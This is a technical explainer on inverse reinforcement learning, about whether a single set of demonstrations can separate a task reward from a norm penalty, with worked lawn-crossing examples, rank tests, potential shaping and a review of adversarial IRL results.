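# Separating a Task Reward from a Penalty in a Single Set of Demonstrations: What Each Assumption Buys and How It Misleads

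## What does one set of demonstrations leave undecided about rewards and penalties?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what a decision maker wants from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, a number for how good each step is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. For many tasks, such as clearing a table, nobody knows how to write the reward down, but people can show how to do the task, so researchers try to recover the reward from demonstrations. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem for longer, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and show that researchers in the two fields independently arrived at closely related equations.

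People's actions usually reflect norms as well as the task at hand. Someone walking to a station might cut across the lawn to get there quickly, but a rule or local custom keeps people off the grass. The task reward, r(s,a), is what the demonstrator gains from action a in situation s, apart from any norm. The penalty, k(s,a), is the non-negative amount that the norm subtracts. Behaviour depends on the total reward, R = r − k. A split is one way to divide R into an r and a k.

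The split between reward and penalty matters when the norm may change, but an analyst who only wants to copy the walker can ignore it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax has varied so little that past data cannot show directly what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish drivers want from cars under the existing tax, then computed how the same drivers would behave under other taxes. The public tax schedule helps a great deal in this case, but most norms have no such schedule.

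### Decisions, policies and noisy choice

A Markov decision process is the usual model of sequential decisions. At each step, the decision maker is in a state s, takes an action a, and earns a reward R(s,a). A transition law P(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s′. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. A demonstration dataset contains one demonstrator's states and actions in one environment, but no rewards.

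In the textbook version, the decision maker always takes the best action. This reveals very little about the reward R. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that an observer learns only that each chosen action was among the best available. A reward that is the same everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes all actions equally good.

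Most work therefore assumes soft-optimal choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely and worse ones still happen. Let Q(s,a) be the long-run value of taking a in s and choosing softly from then on, and V(s) the value of being in s. Then

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The log-odds of two actions in the same state therefore equal the difference in their Q-values. An action worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely. All rewards and penalties below are in units of the demonstrator's noise, so the scale that converts value into log-odds is 1.

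The noise is usually explained in one of two ways. Economists usually assume that the agent always picks the best option, but that the value of each option includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers usually assume that the agent places a small value on unpredictability for its own sake (an "entropy bonus"). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two explanations produce the same values and the same policy when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution and the scales match. An observer therefore cannot tell them apart from any record of states and actions, and the difference does not matter for present purposes.

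A finite record gives only an estimate of π. But as Cao and colleagues note, if the demonstrator keeps returning to every state, the share of visits to state s on which they take action a converges to π(a|s), and the same kind of counting yields the transition law P. We therefore assume that the analyst knows π, P and γ exactly. More demonstrations of the same kind will not settle any question that remains open under this assumption.

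### What behaviour fixes about the total reward

Rearranging the three equations gives the reward in terms of the policy:

R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s,a]

The analyst knows the first term on the right but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its value function, so behaviour puts no limit on V. Counting unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and m actions, the reward consists of nm numbers. The policy gives n(m − 1) independent constraints, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, which leaves n numbers free, one for each state. On a grid of 36 cells with four moves, the reward has 144 entries, the policy fixes 108 combinations of them, and 36 stay open.

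The general result is the potential-shaping theorem. Take a fixed transition law and discount factor, and two bounded rewards R₁ and R₂. They produce the same soft-optimal policy if and only if, for some function η of the state (the "potential"),

R₁(s,a) − R₂(s,a) = η(s) − γ E[η(s′) | s,a] for every s and a.

To prove one direction, we show that adding η(s) − γ E[η(s′)|s,a] to a reward R leaves the policy unchanged. If Q and V are the values under R, we can try Q + η as the new action values. Adding η(s) to every action value in a state raises the log-sum by η(s), so the new state value is V + η. When we substitute these values into the first equation, the γ E[η(s′)] from the future value cancels the one subtracted from the reward, leaving Q + η on both sides. For γ below 1 the equation has only one bounded solution, so Q + η gives the correct action values. The policy depends on Q − V,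 and η cancels in that difference.

The converse follows from the rearranged equation. If two rewards share a policy, subtracting the second reward's equation from the first's cancels the log π terms, so the rewards differ by a shaping term with η = V₁ − V₂.

Shaping can work like a refundable deposit. Let γ be 0.9, and let η be 1 in a park and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then subtracts 0.9 from the reward for every step that ends in the park and adds 1 for every step that begins there. The 1 arrives one step after the 0.9 is subtracted, so at the gate its discounted value is 0.9. The two cancel, and nobody has a reason to walk differently. An analyst who recovered this version of the reward would find a penalty for entering the park and could easily mistake it for a norm against going there.

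Three papers developed the theorem, with somewhat different claims. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that under ordinary, noiseless optimality, adding a potential difference never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other additive change is safe in every environment. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how ambiguous utilities are in a two-period economic model with noisy choice. The utilities have a unique solution only once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the private shocks, and the present and future payoff of one reference option. Cao and colleagues stated the form used here, which covers soft-optimal choice over an infinite horizon in a single known environment.

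It is a best case, too. The theorem needs every action to have positive probability, and soft-optimal choice guarantees that. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the entropy bonus with a different smoothing term in a choice between two actions worth 0 and 2. The agent then never takes the worse action, and its reward could be any amount lower without a trace in behaviour. (The result does not depend on having finitely many states and actions, however: Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to continuous ones.)

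A good fit to the demonstrations is little evidence that a reward is correct. If v is set to zero everywhere, for example, the reward is log π(a|s), which only restates the observed frequencies. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but it generally differs from the true reward, and the two can predict different behaviour once the transition law changes.

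Analysts can resolve this first ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Kang shows that, given the policy, the equation for V then has a single solution, and V determines the rest of R. If the assumed anchor reward is wrong, the resulting R is also wrong but fits the demonstrations just as perfectly. Analysts can also use demonstrations from more than one setting. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or in suitable cases two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant if the reward itself is the same in both.

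The problem nearly disappears when a choice is one-off, because there is no future payoff to confuse with the immediate one. Magnac and Thesmar note that in this static case the differences in utility between options can be recovered outright.

### Dividing the total between task and norm

Even if the analyst knows R exactly, with no shaping left over, R does not determine the split between reward r and penalty k. For any split (r, k) and any function c(s,a) that keeps k + c non-negative, the pair (r + c, k + c) is also a valid split. The extra reward and extra penalty for each action cancel, so R, every value and every choice probability stay the same.

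The split between r and k creates a much larger ambiguity than shaping does. On the grid with 36 cells and four moves, r and k together have 288 entries. Behaviour still fixes only 108 combinations of them, which leaves 180 directions open, 36 from shaping and 144 from the split. Requiring k ≥ 0 rules out some values but doesn't reduce the number of open directions.

The remedies that work for shaping do not separate the task reward r from the penalty k. Anchoring the total reward R determines only R, which is the difference r − k. A second environment does not help either if the same norm holds there with the same force, because behaviour in both environments depends only on r − k.

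Since r = R + k, the requirement k ≥ 0 implies only that the task reward is never lower than the total reward. It sets no upper limit on the task reward. It also always allows k = 0, so a demonstrator who follows no norm and has peculiar tastes can explain any dataset.

Existing methods mostly avoid the question by assuming that either the reward or the constraint is known. In inverse constraint learning, the analyst knows the task reward and looks for the constraint. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), for example, an inner loop trains a policy to maximise the known reward under the current guess at the constraint, and the procedure adjusts the guess until the policy's trajectories resemble the expert's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) instead take the constraint costs and limits as known and the reward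 as unknown. Both are sensible engineering choices, but an analyst who has only the demonstrations knows neither the reward nor the constraint.

The smallest example with the whole difficulty in it is a single junction. A walker comes to a lawn with a path around it. Both routes come out at the same gate, so whatever happens afterwards is the same and cancels. On 20% of occasions the walker takes the shortcut over the grass, and on 80% the path. Let d be what the shortcut is worth to the walker apart from any norm (mostly the time saved, less any bother with mud) and k the penalty on stepping on the grass. The path has value zero. Then

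d − k = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386

Shaping is no trouble here, because it adds the same amount to both routes. The equation describes a line of pairs (d, k), and each point on it fits perfectly. Three of them:

| Worth of shortcut, d | Penalty, k | The walker it describes | On the grass now | On the grass if the norm is lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | Does not care which way to go, and mildly respects the norm | 20% | 50% |
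| 1 | 2.386 | Would like to save the time, and respects the norm more | 20% | 73% |
| −1.386 | 0 | Dislikes walking on grass; no norm at work | 20% | 20% |

The last column comes from setting k to zero, which makes the probability of the shortcut eᵈ/(1 + eᵈ). As d varies along the line, this probability ranges from 20% to just under 100%. The data therefore support the prediction that lifting a norm that penalises only the grass will not make this walker use the grass less, but that is not enough to tell a park authority whether the lawn will survive.

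Counting more walks does not separate d from k. A thousand walks would locate the figure −1.386 to within about 0.16 either way, but the line of d and k values that fit it would still be unbounded. A Bayesian analysis does not separate them either. All points on the line give the data the same probability, so updating a prior over d and k leaves their relative weights unchanged. As long as the norm stays in force and nothing else changes, the three walkers are interchangeable.

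### Norms that set a limit

A penalty reduces the reward for each violation. Many norms look more like a quota, allowing some walking on the grass but not too much. A norm of this form leaves no more distinctive a mark on behaviour than a penalty does.

The standard model of a quota is the constrained Markov decision process. Each action has a cost ψ(s,a), and the demonstrator maximises reward subject to a limit b on the expected discounted total of those costs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that, under two conditions, there is a number ξ ≥ 0 such that the constrained demonstrator behaves exactly like an unconstrained one with reward r − ξψ. This ξ is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, the penalty per unit of cost at which the demonstrator would choose to stay within the limit without being required to. If the limit does not bind, ξ is zero. The first condition is, roughly,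 that some policy keeps the expected total strictly below b. The second is that the smoothing term makes the best policy unique, as the entropy bonus does. Without the second condition, the constrained optimum is still optimal for the modified reward, but other policies may be as well.

A limit on expected cost therefore acts as a penalty k = ξψ, and the split between reward and penalty remains just as ambiguous. At the junction, suppose the norm allows at most one walk in five over the grass. A walker with d = 1 would take the shortcut 73% of the time without the limit, so the limit binds, and the multiplier that brings 73% down to 20% is 2.386. For d = 0, the multiplier is 1.386. For d = −1.386, the walker already takes the shortcut 20% of the time, so the multiplier is zero. These three cases match the three rows of the table.

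Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give an almost identical example. Two actions have rewards 0 and 2, and a limit allows the second in at most 75% of choices. Without the limit, the agent would choose the second action 88% of the time, so the limit binds at 75%. An observer who ignores the limit infers a reward advantage of ln 3, or about 1.10, instead of the true value of 2. An observer who knows the limit's cost function and threshold can infer only that the advantage is at least ln 3, because the limit would hold an agent with any larger advantage to the same 75%. For soft-optimal choice, their general theorem implies that the rewards that fit the behaviour are exactly those formed by taking log π, the reward an observer could infer by ignoring the limits, and adding any shaping term and any non-negative multiple of each binding limit's cost.

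The equivalence holds only for one environment and one task reward, because ξ depends on both. Suppose that on a rainy day the shortcut becomes worth 2 to the walker with d = 1. If the norm is a fixed penalty of 2.386, the grass share rises to about 40%, but if it is a quota of one in five, the share stays at 20% and the multiplier rises to 3.386. An analyst cannot tell from the original dataset which kind of norm the walker follows.

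The equivalence does not cover an outright ban. Soft-optimal choice gives every action some probability as long as rewards are finite. A walker who never steps on the grass therefore corresponds to an infinite penalty, and any finite d then fits.

### Where the missing information comes from

With only one dataset, the analyst has to choose a split between r and k by assumption. The assumption identifies a single split only if it rules out every change to r and k that would leave behaviour the same, which a rank calculation can check for linear restrictions. Five assumptions might achieve this. The task reward may depend only on the state the demonstrator is in, not on how it got there. The analyst may know the sanction function, which specifies the punishment for each violation and its probability. The norm may penalise only a few states or actions. The simplest pair of r and k that fits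 the demonstrations may be the right one. Or somebody may have stated the norm in words, for instance on a sign at the edge of a lawn.

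## What must an assumption do to separate the two?

An assumption separates the task reward from the penalty if no two splits that satisfy it produce the same behaviour. Many assumptions limit r and k to linear classes, meaning weighted sums of known patterns. For these, the analyst can use linear algebra to determine whether the assumption succeeds before seeing any choices.

### The rank test

Suppose the task reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes saved or distance walked. The analyst knows the features but not the weights. Write each feature as a column of numbers, with one entry for every state–action pair, and put the columns side by side in a matrix Φ. A second matrix, Ψ, has one column for each pattern of costs that the norm might impose. A third, U, holds the shaping terms, with one column for each state. (The column for a state is η(s) − γ E[η(s′)|s,a] when η is 1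 in that state and 0 elsewhere.)

Take any two splits, (r, k) and (r′, k′), that satisfy the assumption. By the potential-shaping theorem, they produce the same behaviour if and only if their total rewards differ by a shaping term u:

(r − r′) − (k − k′) = u

Here r − r′ is a combination of the columns of Φ, k − k′ a combination of the columns of Ψ, and the shaping term u a combination of the columns of U. The split is unique if the equation holds only when all three are zero. Otherwise, the analyst can change the task reward r and the penalty k together without changing any choice probability.

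The rank of a matrix is the number of independent columns it has. In terms of ranks, the condition is

rank [Φ, Ψ, U] = rank Φ + rank Ψ + rank U

where the matrix on the left is all three side by side. If the classes overlap, the left-hand side is smaller, and the shortfall is the number of directions in which the split remains open. With no assumptions at all on the grid of 36 cells and four moves, Φ and Ψ each have rank 144 and U has rank 36, which makes 324. A matrix with 144 rows cannot have a rank above 144, so the shortfall is 180, the same number that counting unknowns gave.

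Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove a version of this for norms that set limits with known costs. They combine shaping and costs in one matrix, Ξ = [U, Ψ], and require rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ. Exactly one task reward in the class then fits the demonstrations. Any reward that fits differs from the true one by a shaping term plus a combination of costs, and any two rewards in the class differ by a combination of features. Under the rank condition, only a difference of zero can be written both ways, so a reward in the class that fits must equal the true one.

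Two changes extend Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result to an unknown penalty. First, Ψ needs a column for every pattern the norm might follow, so a norm that might penalise any of ten cells, each by its own amount, needs ten columns. Second, the condition must prevent the penalty from being mistaken for shaping. Their condition allows this mistake because it only has to make the task reward identifiable. The three-way condition above does so for both the task reward and the penalty.

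The matrices should include only the state–action pairs that the demonstrator can reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that behaviour does not constrain the rewards of pairs that the demonstrator visits with probability zero.

### Why constants need separate treatment

Adding the same number c to every reward is a form of shaping, because setting η to c/(1 − γ) in every state gives a shaping term of c/(1 − γ) − γc/(1 − γ) = c. So if the columns of Φ can add up to a constant, the test fails. It always fails for a class with one feature for each state, because those features sum to 1 everywhere.

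This failure is harmless for the task reward if the process never ends, because adding a constant to the reward then does not affect behaviour in any environment. The analyst can therefore accept a task reward that is unique up to a constant and allow the rank to fall short by one. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) does this when combining demonstrations from two environments. With n states and d independent features, it requires a rank of 2n + d if the features cannot produce a constant, and 2n + d − 1 if they can.

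A constant in the penalty class matters more, because the analyst wants to know the size of the penalty. A norm that penalises every action equally does not change behaviour, so the analyst cannot tell from behaviour whether it exists. The simplest remedy is to assume that the norm leaves at least one known action unpenalised.

Anything the demonstrator cannot influence causes the same problem. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves on its own, no number of demonstrators will identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant. A bonus for every sunny day gives nobody a reason to act differently. A penalty for being outdoors on Sundays does not show in the demonstrations of someone who has to be outdoors every day.

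### Measuring the task reward where the norm is silent

At the lawn, behaviour determines only d − k = −1.386. The rank test fails because the feature "takes the shortcut" and the cost pattern "steps on the grass" have identical columns, with 1 for the shortcut and 0 for the path, so equal increases in d and k cancel.

Now suppose the same dataset includes a second junction. The shortcut there saves the same time but crosses a paved yard, and no norm applies. The walker takes it 73% of the time. At this junction

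d = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1

and putting d = 1 into the first equation gives k ≈ 2.39. Of the three walkers who were interchangeable at the lawn, only the one who wants to save time and respects the norm more strongly is left.

The matrices now have four rows, one for each route at each junction:

| Route | Task feature | Penalty | Shaping, lawn | Shaping, yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut over the lawn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
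| Path around the lawn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut through the yard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Path around the yard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No column is a combination of the others, so the joint rank is 4, which equals 1 + 1 + 2. More data also become useful. A thousand walks at each junction would locate k to within about ±0.21, but no number of walks at the lawn alone would locate it.

The second junction works because it offers a norm-free choice, meaning a choice between actions that the norm doesn't penalise. The analyst can use norm-free choices to measure the task reward, then find the penalty by subtraction. More generally, if the norm-free pairs are enough on their own to give [Φ, U] its full rank, they determine the task reward, and the analyst needs no assumption about the form of the penalty anywhere else. With 20 features on the 36-cell grid, that takes at least 20 + 36 = 56 norm-free pairs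 out of 144.

A norm-free choice can still reflect penalties further along. If one of two ordinary streets leads to the lawn, the walker's choice between them depends partly on the penalty for crossing it. This does not matter at the two junctions, because both routes end at the same place. In general, the analyst has to work out the future values along with the feature weights, which is why U belongs in the test.

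The method also depends on the task reward being the same in both places. Suppose the walker dislikes mud, so the shortcut is worth 0.4 over the lawn and 1 through the yard. The true penalty is then 1.79, but the analyst still infers 2.39. If the park lifts the norm, the analyst expects the walker to cross the grass 73% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. The mistake does not show in the data, because a model with two unknowns can fit two percentages exactly.

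An unnoticed norm against cutting through the yard biases the answer the other way. If the norm is mild, with a penalty of 0.5, then d is really 1.5 and k is 2.89. Comparing the two junctions shows only how much heavier the penalty is on the lawn than in the yard.

A class can also pass the test and still give a very imprecise estimate of the penalty. Suppose the second shortcut crosses a grass verge, where the penalty is 90% of the one on the lawn. The two log-odds are d − k and d − 0.9k, which are independent, so the rank is full. But k is now ten times the difference between them, so any error in that difference becomes an error ten times as large in k. With a thousand walks at each junction, an estimate of 2.4 for k would have a margin of error of about ±2.1.

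Rolland and colleagues warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition law. Columns that cancel exactly under the true law will usually not quite cancel under an estimated one, so a class that should fail can appear to pass. Cao and colleagues recommend using the matrix's singular values to check how close the equations come to failing. A singular value near zero means that some combination of columns nearly cancels. For their problem with two environments, they compare the largest singular value with the second smallest, because constants always make the smallest zero.

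### What signs alone give

If the dataset has only the lawn, the analyst might still know the signs. A penalty is never negative, and saving time is presumably worth something, so d ≥ 0. Since k = d + 1.386, these two assumptions give k ≥ 1.386. They set no upper limit on k and do not favour any value above 1.386 over another.

The bound d ≥ 0 is still useful because it raises the minimum grass use that the park authority should expect from 20% to 50% if it lifts the norm. An upper limit on d would also set a maximum. If the shortcut were worth at most 3, the penalty would be at most 4.39, and the walker would use the grass at most 95% of the time after the norm was lifted.

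The sign assumptions reveal a penalty only when people avoid something they are assumed to like. If the walker took the shortcut 60% of the time, d − k would be 0.41, and k = 0 would satisfy both assumptions. If d ≥ 0 is false, the analyst can infer a penalty that does not exist. A walker who dislikes grass, with d = −1.386 and no penalty, also takes the shortcut 20% of the time and appears to face a penalty of at least 1.386.

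### A binding limit hides the size of the reward

Knowing exactly what the norm forbids does not always help separate the task reward from the penalty. In the two-action example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), knowing that the limit is 75% does not make it possible to recover the true reward advantage of 2, and the rank test shows why.

Each column lists the first action's entry above the second's. The limit's cost column is (0, 1), because only the second action counts towards the limit. Shaping adds the same amount to both actions, so its column is proportional to (1, 1). Any pair of numbers is a linear combination of these two columns, so any reward feature is a combination of shaping and cost. Every reward class with a non-zero feature therefore fails the test.

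An agent with an advantage of 2 and a multiplier of 0.90 chooses the second action 75% of the time, and so does one with an advantage of 5 and a multiplier of 3.90. Lifting the limit would separate the two agents, since the first would then choose that action 88% of the time and the second 99%.

The ambiguity disappears if the limit does not bind. Suppose the agent chose the second action only 60% of the time, so that the limit had no effect. The multiplier would then be zero, and the advantage would be exactly ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The analyst must know the threshold as well as the cost to conclude this. Without the threshold, 60% would be as ambiguous as the walker's 20%. A norm-free choice would also resolve the ambiguity. If the same two actions were available somewhere that the limit did not count them, the agent would choose the second 88% of the time there, which would reveal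 the advantage of 2.

### The test on a grid

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) tested their condition on a simulated grid of 36 cells with four moves. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a random neighbouring cell. The true task reward is 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere. The demonstrator may spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted rectangles of cells.

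The two reward classes compared both depend only on the cell. The smaller class has a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells and passes the test, with a joint rank of 20 + 36 + 2 = 58. The larger class has a feature for each of the 36 cells, so it can reproduce a constant and the cost of either rectangle, and its joint rank therefore falls short by at least three.

For each class, they inferred one reward that accounted for the limits and one that ignored them. They used the demonstrator's exact behaviour, so there was no sampling error. They then compared the demonstrator with an agent trained on each inferred reward, first with the limits in force and then with the limits lifted. The error is the total difference in how the two divide their time among state–action pairs, and it ranges from 0 (identical behaviour) to 2 (no overlap).

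| Inference | Reward features | Error, limits in force | Error, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes limits into account | 20 boundary cells | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Takes limits into account | All 36 cells | below 0.00001 | 0.021 |
| Ignores limits | 20 boundary cells | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| Ignores limits | All 36 cells | 0.0093 | 0.28 |

When inference took the limits into account, both classes reproduced the original behaviour almost perfectly, but only the class that passed the test still did so after the limits were lifted. The last row shows the result of mistaking a norm for a preference. With a feature for every cell, the inferred reward can assign low reward to the rectangles themselves. It fits the original behaviour fairly well, but the agent keeps avoiding the rectangles even when they are allowed.

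The 0.021 in the second row, which suggests that failing the test does little harm, depends on which reward the algorithm found. A reward with 10 added in every cell of one rectangle would fit the demonstrations equally well if the multiplier on that rectangle's limit also rose by 10. An agent with that reward would go straight to the rectangle once the limit was removed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm started with every weight at zero and ended near the true reward.

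The method of selection also mattered a lot in their experiments with sampled data. Using all 36 features, they bounded either the sum of the absolute weights or the sum of the squared weights. The first bound gave rewards much closer to the true one. They attribute this to the fact that it tends to produce rewards with few non-zero entries, and the true reward had only two.

### Restrictions and normalisations

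Some assumptions produce a unique answer for any data. Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, for example, an analyst can choose any value function and still find a total reward that fits. This choice is a normalisation, meaning that it picks one member from each set of equivalent answers and is compatible with every policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a method for recovering rewards under a broad family of normalisations that impose a linear condition on the rewards in each state, such as fixing the reward of an anchor action.

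A restriction, by contrast, rules out some behaviour, so the demonstrations can contradict it. Assuming that the total reward depends only on the state is a restriction, because one unknown per state must then satisfy an equation for nearly every state–action pair.

The ranks show how far the data can test an assumption. A class that passes the test has rank Φ + rank Ψ + rank U independent quantities to adjust, and it has to match one quantity for each state–action pair. At the lawn and the yard both numbers are 4, so the assumption that the shortcut is worth the same in both places fits any two percentages. Only the sign of k could show that the assumption was wrong, and only if the walker used the grass more often than the yard. A third junction, with the same time saving and no norm, would give 5 quantities to adjust and 6 to match. The walker would then have to take that shortcut 73%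 of the time as well, and any other figure would show that some part of the assumption was wrong. On Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's grid, the smaller class has 58 quantities to adjust and 144 to match, which leaves 86 independent constraints that the data could violate.

Methods that infer a reward and a constraint together use both approaches. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Liu and Zhu, who assume that the reward and the constraint are both linear in known features. This gives a unique constraint for each candidate reward. But linearity alone does not separate the two, because equal amounts of a shared feature added to both still cancel.

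Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, restrict only the task reward, to features that they choose by hand. The penalty can take any form, so the rank test fails. According to the survey, they instead let the task features explain as much of the total reward as possible and count the remainder as the constraint. In simulated tests in new scenarios, their task success rates were up to 72% higher than those of the next best method. The rule works well if the task features cannot represent the constraint. In the lawn example, if "takes the shortcut" were a task feature, the rule would assign the whole −1.386 to the walker's tastes and leave nothing to count as a norm.

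*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) identifies this need for a rule as an open problem. To learn rewards and constraints together, analysts must specify which combinations they prefer. Such a preference can act as a normalisation and still matter a great deal. For example, setting k to zero everywhere always fits, but it also predicts that lifting the norm will change nothing.

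## What does it buy to assume that the task reward depends only on the state?

A state-only reward, r(s), depends on where the demonstrator is, not on what they do there. A walker has such a reward if they care only about reaching the station and how pleasant each place along the way is, but not if they also mind climbing. Machine-learning researchers adopted this assumption to get rid of potential shaping, without norms in mind. The restriction separates a task reward from a penalty only if the analyst also knows that the norm does not penalize certain actions.

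### Removing potential shaping

Suppose two state-only rewards, r₁ and r₂, produce the same behaviour. By the potential-shaping theorem,

r₁(s) − r₂(s) = η(s) − γ E[η(s′) | s,a] for every action a

The left-hand side is the same for every action, so every action in s must lead to the same expected η. If the actions lead to sufficiently varied next states, η must be constant, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

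Shaping is worth removing because it can lead to the wrong behaviour when the environment changes. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A, which has a reward of +1, and action b leads to B, which has a reward of −1. Both A and B lead back to S. A shaped reward that gives +1 for taking a, −1 for taking b and 0 for returning to S produces the same behaviour. If the destinations are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent with the shaped reward still takes a and lands in B, while an agent with the true reward switches to b.

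Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The policy generates behaviour, and the classifier estimates whether a given step came from the demonstrator or from the policy. It scores a step from s to s′ as

f = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is meant to be the reward, and h is a potential that can absorb any shaping. The classifier estimates the probability that the step came from the demonstrator as exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), where π is the current policy. The policy receives the log-odds, f − log π(a|s), as its reward, so it learns to take steps that look like the demonstrator's. If the policy matches the demonstrator exactly, the classifier can do no better than 50%, and f must equal log π(a|s).

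Whether g is then the true reward depends on how the states are connected. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. Theorem 5.1 shows that if the environment is decomposable and the true reward is state-only, any state-only reward that reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour equals the true one up to a constant. It therefore gives the right behaviour under every other transition law as well. Conversely, Theorem 5.2 shows that only a state-only reward can be right under every transition law.

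The first test used small random environments with 16 states and four actions, in which a single state carried a reward. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. A version whose g could also depend on the action recovered a shaped reward instead.

They also ran two transfer tests. In each, AIRL learned a reward from demonstrations in one environment, and a new agent then trained on that reward in a changed environment. One test moved a wall in a maze so that it blocked the old route. The other disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" whose task was to run forwards. For comparison, they carried over a policy that had learned to imitate the demonstrator without recovering any reward. Higher scores are better:

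| What the new agent used | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, action-dependent | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Imitated policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. With the ant, it reached less than half the true reward's score, but the agent moved forwards, which none of the alternatives achieved.

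The restriction seems to matter more in the ant test than the adversarial training does. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) report scores of 141.1 and 145.5 on the same test for two other methods that also learned state-only rewards. But the restriction is not enough when a method fits badly. Fu and colleagues also applied it to an older adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories. That method had not learned even the original tasks well, and it failed both transfer tests with and without the restriction.

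### What the guarantee requires

When AIRL reaches its optimum, f equals log π(a|s), which an analyst could also find by counting choices. Kang therefore points out that the adversarial training supplies no new information about the demonstrator. All the work lies in dividing log π into a reward and a potential. With a state-only reward and deterministic transitions, the division has to satisfy

g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γ V(s′) − V(s)

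for every possible step. If all states are linked, the only solutions are h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c for some constant c. Kang lists four conditions for this result and shows what happens when each one fails.

The true reward and g must both depend only on the state. If g may also depend on the action, then for any h the analyst picks, some g fits, so all the shaping ambiguity returns.

Transitions must be deterministic. If they are random, f depends on the next state s′ but log π(a|s) does not, so in general the two cannot be equal. A later variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues avoids this problem by replacing h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the environment. But Kang notes that the reward may still not be unique, because two actions can lead to different distributions over next states and still have the same expected η.

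Cao and colleagues show that, when transitions are random, the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only ones whose expected next value never depends on the action. Linked states guarantee this if each state offers as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Without that condition, linked states may not be enough. For example, if someone has only one action available and it might lead to any state, all states are linked, but we can learn nothing about the reward from their choices.

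The steps must also cover the states and link them together. Suppose a walker on a grid coloured like a chessboard has to move exactly one cell up, down, left or right at every step. Every move changes the colour, so no cell leads to both colours in one step, and the light and dark cells form two unlinked groups. Adding the same amount to the reward of every light cell doesn't change behaviour, because the walker spends every other step on a light cell whatever they do. If the walker may also stand still, the two groups become linked and the ambiguity disappears.

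Finally, the training must reach the optimum, or f will describe an unfinished policy and classifier rather than the demonstrator. Ni and colleagues re-implemented AIRL and found that, even after extensive tuning, it reached only 0% to 19% of the expert's score on four simulated robot tasks. An analyst who already knows the choice probabilities can skip the training and solve for V directly, because Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward fits if and only if a certain set of linear equations in V has a solution.

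### A norm about places

If all these conditions hold and the norm is "do not stand on the grass", the task reward and the penalty both depend only on the state, and so does the total reward, R(s) = r(s) − k(s). The analyst can recover R up to a constant but, as at the lawn, cannot tell a dislike of grass from a norm against standing on it. On the grid with 36 cells, r and k together have 72 entries. Behaviour fixes 35 independent combinations of them, which leaves 37 degrees of freedom undetermined, one for the split between r and k in each cell and one for the constant in R.

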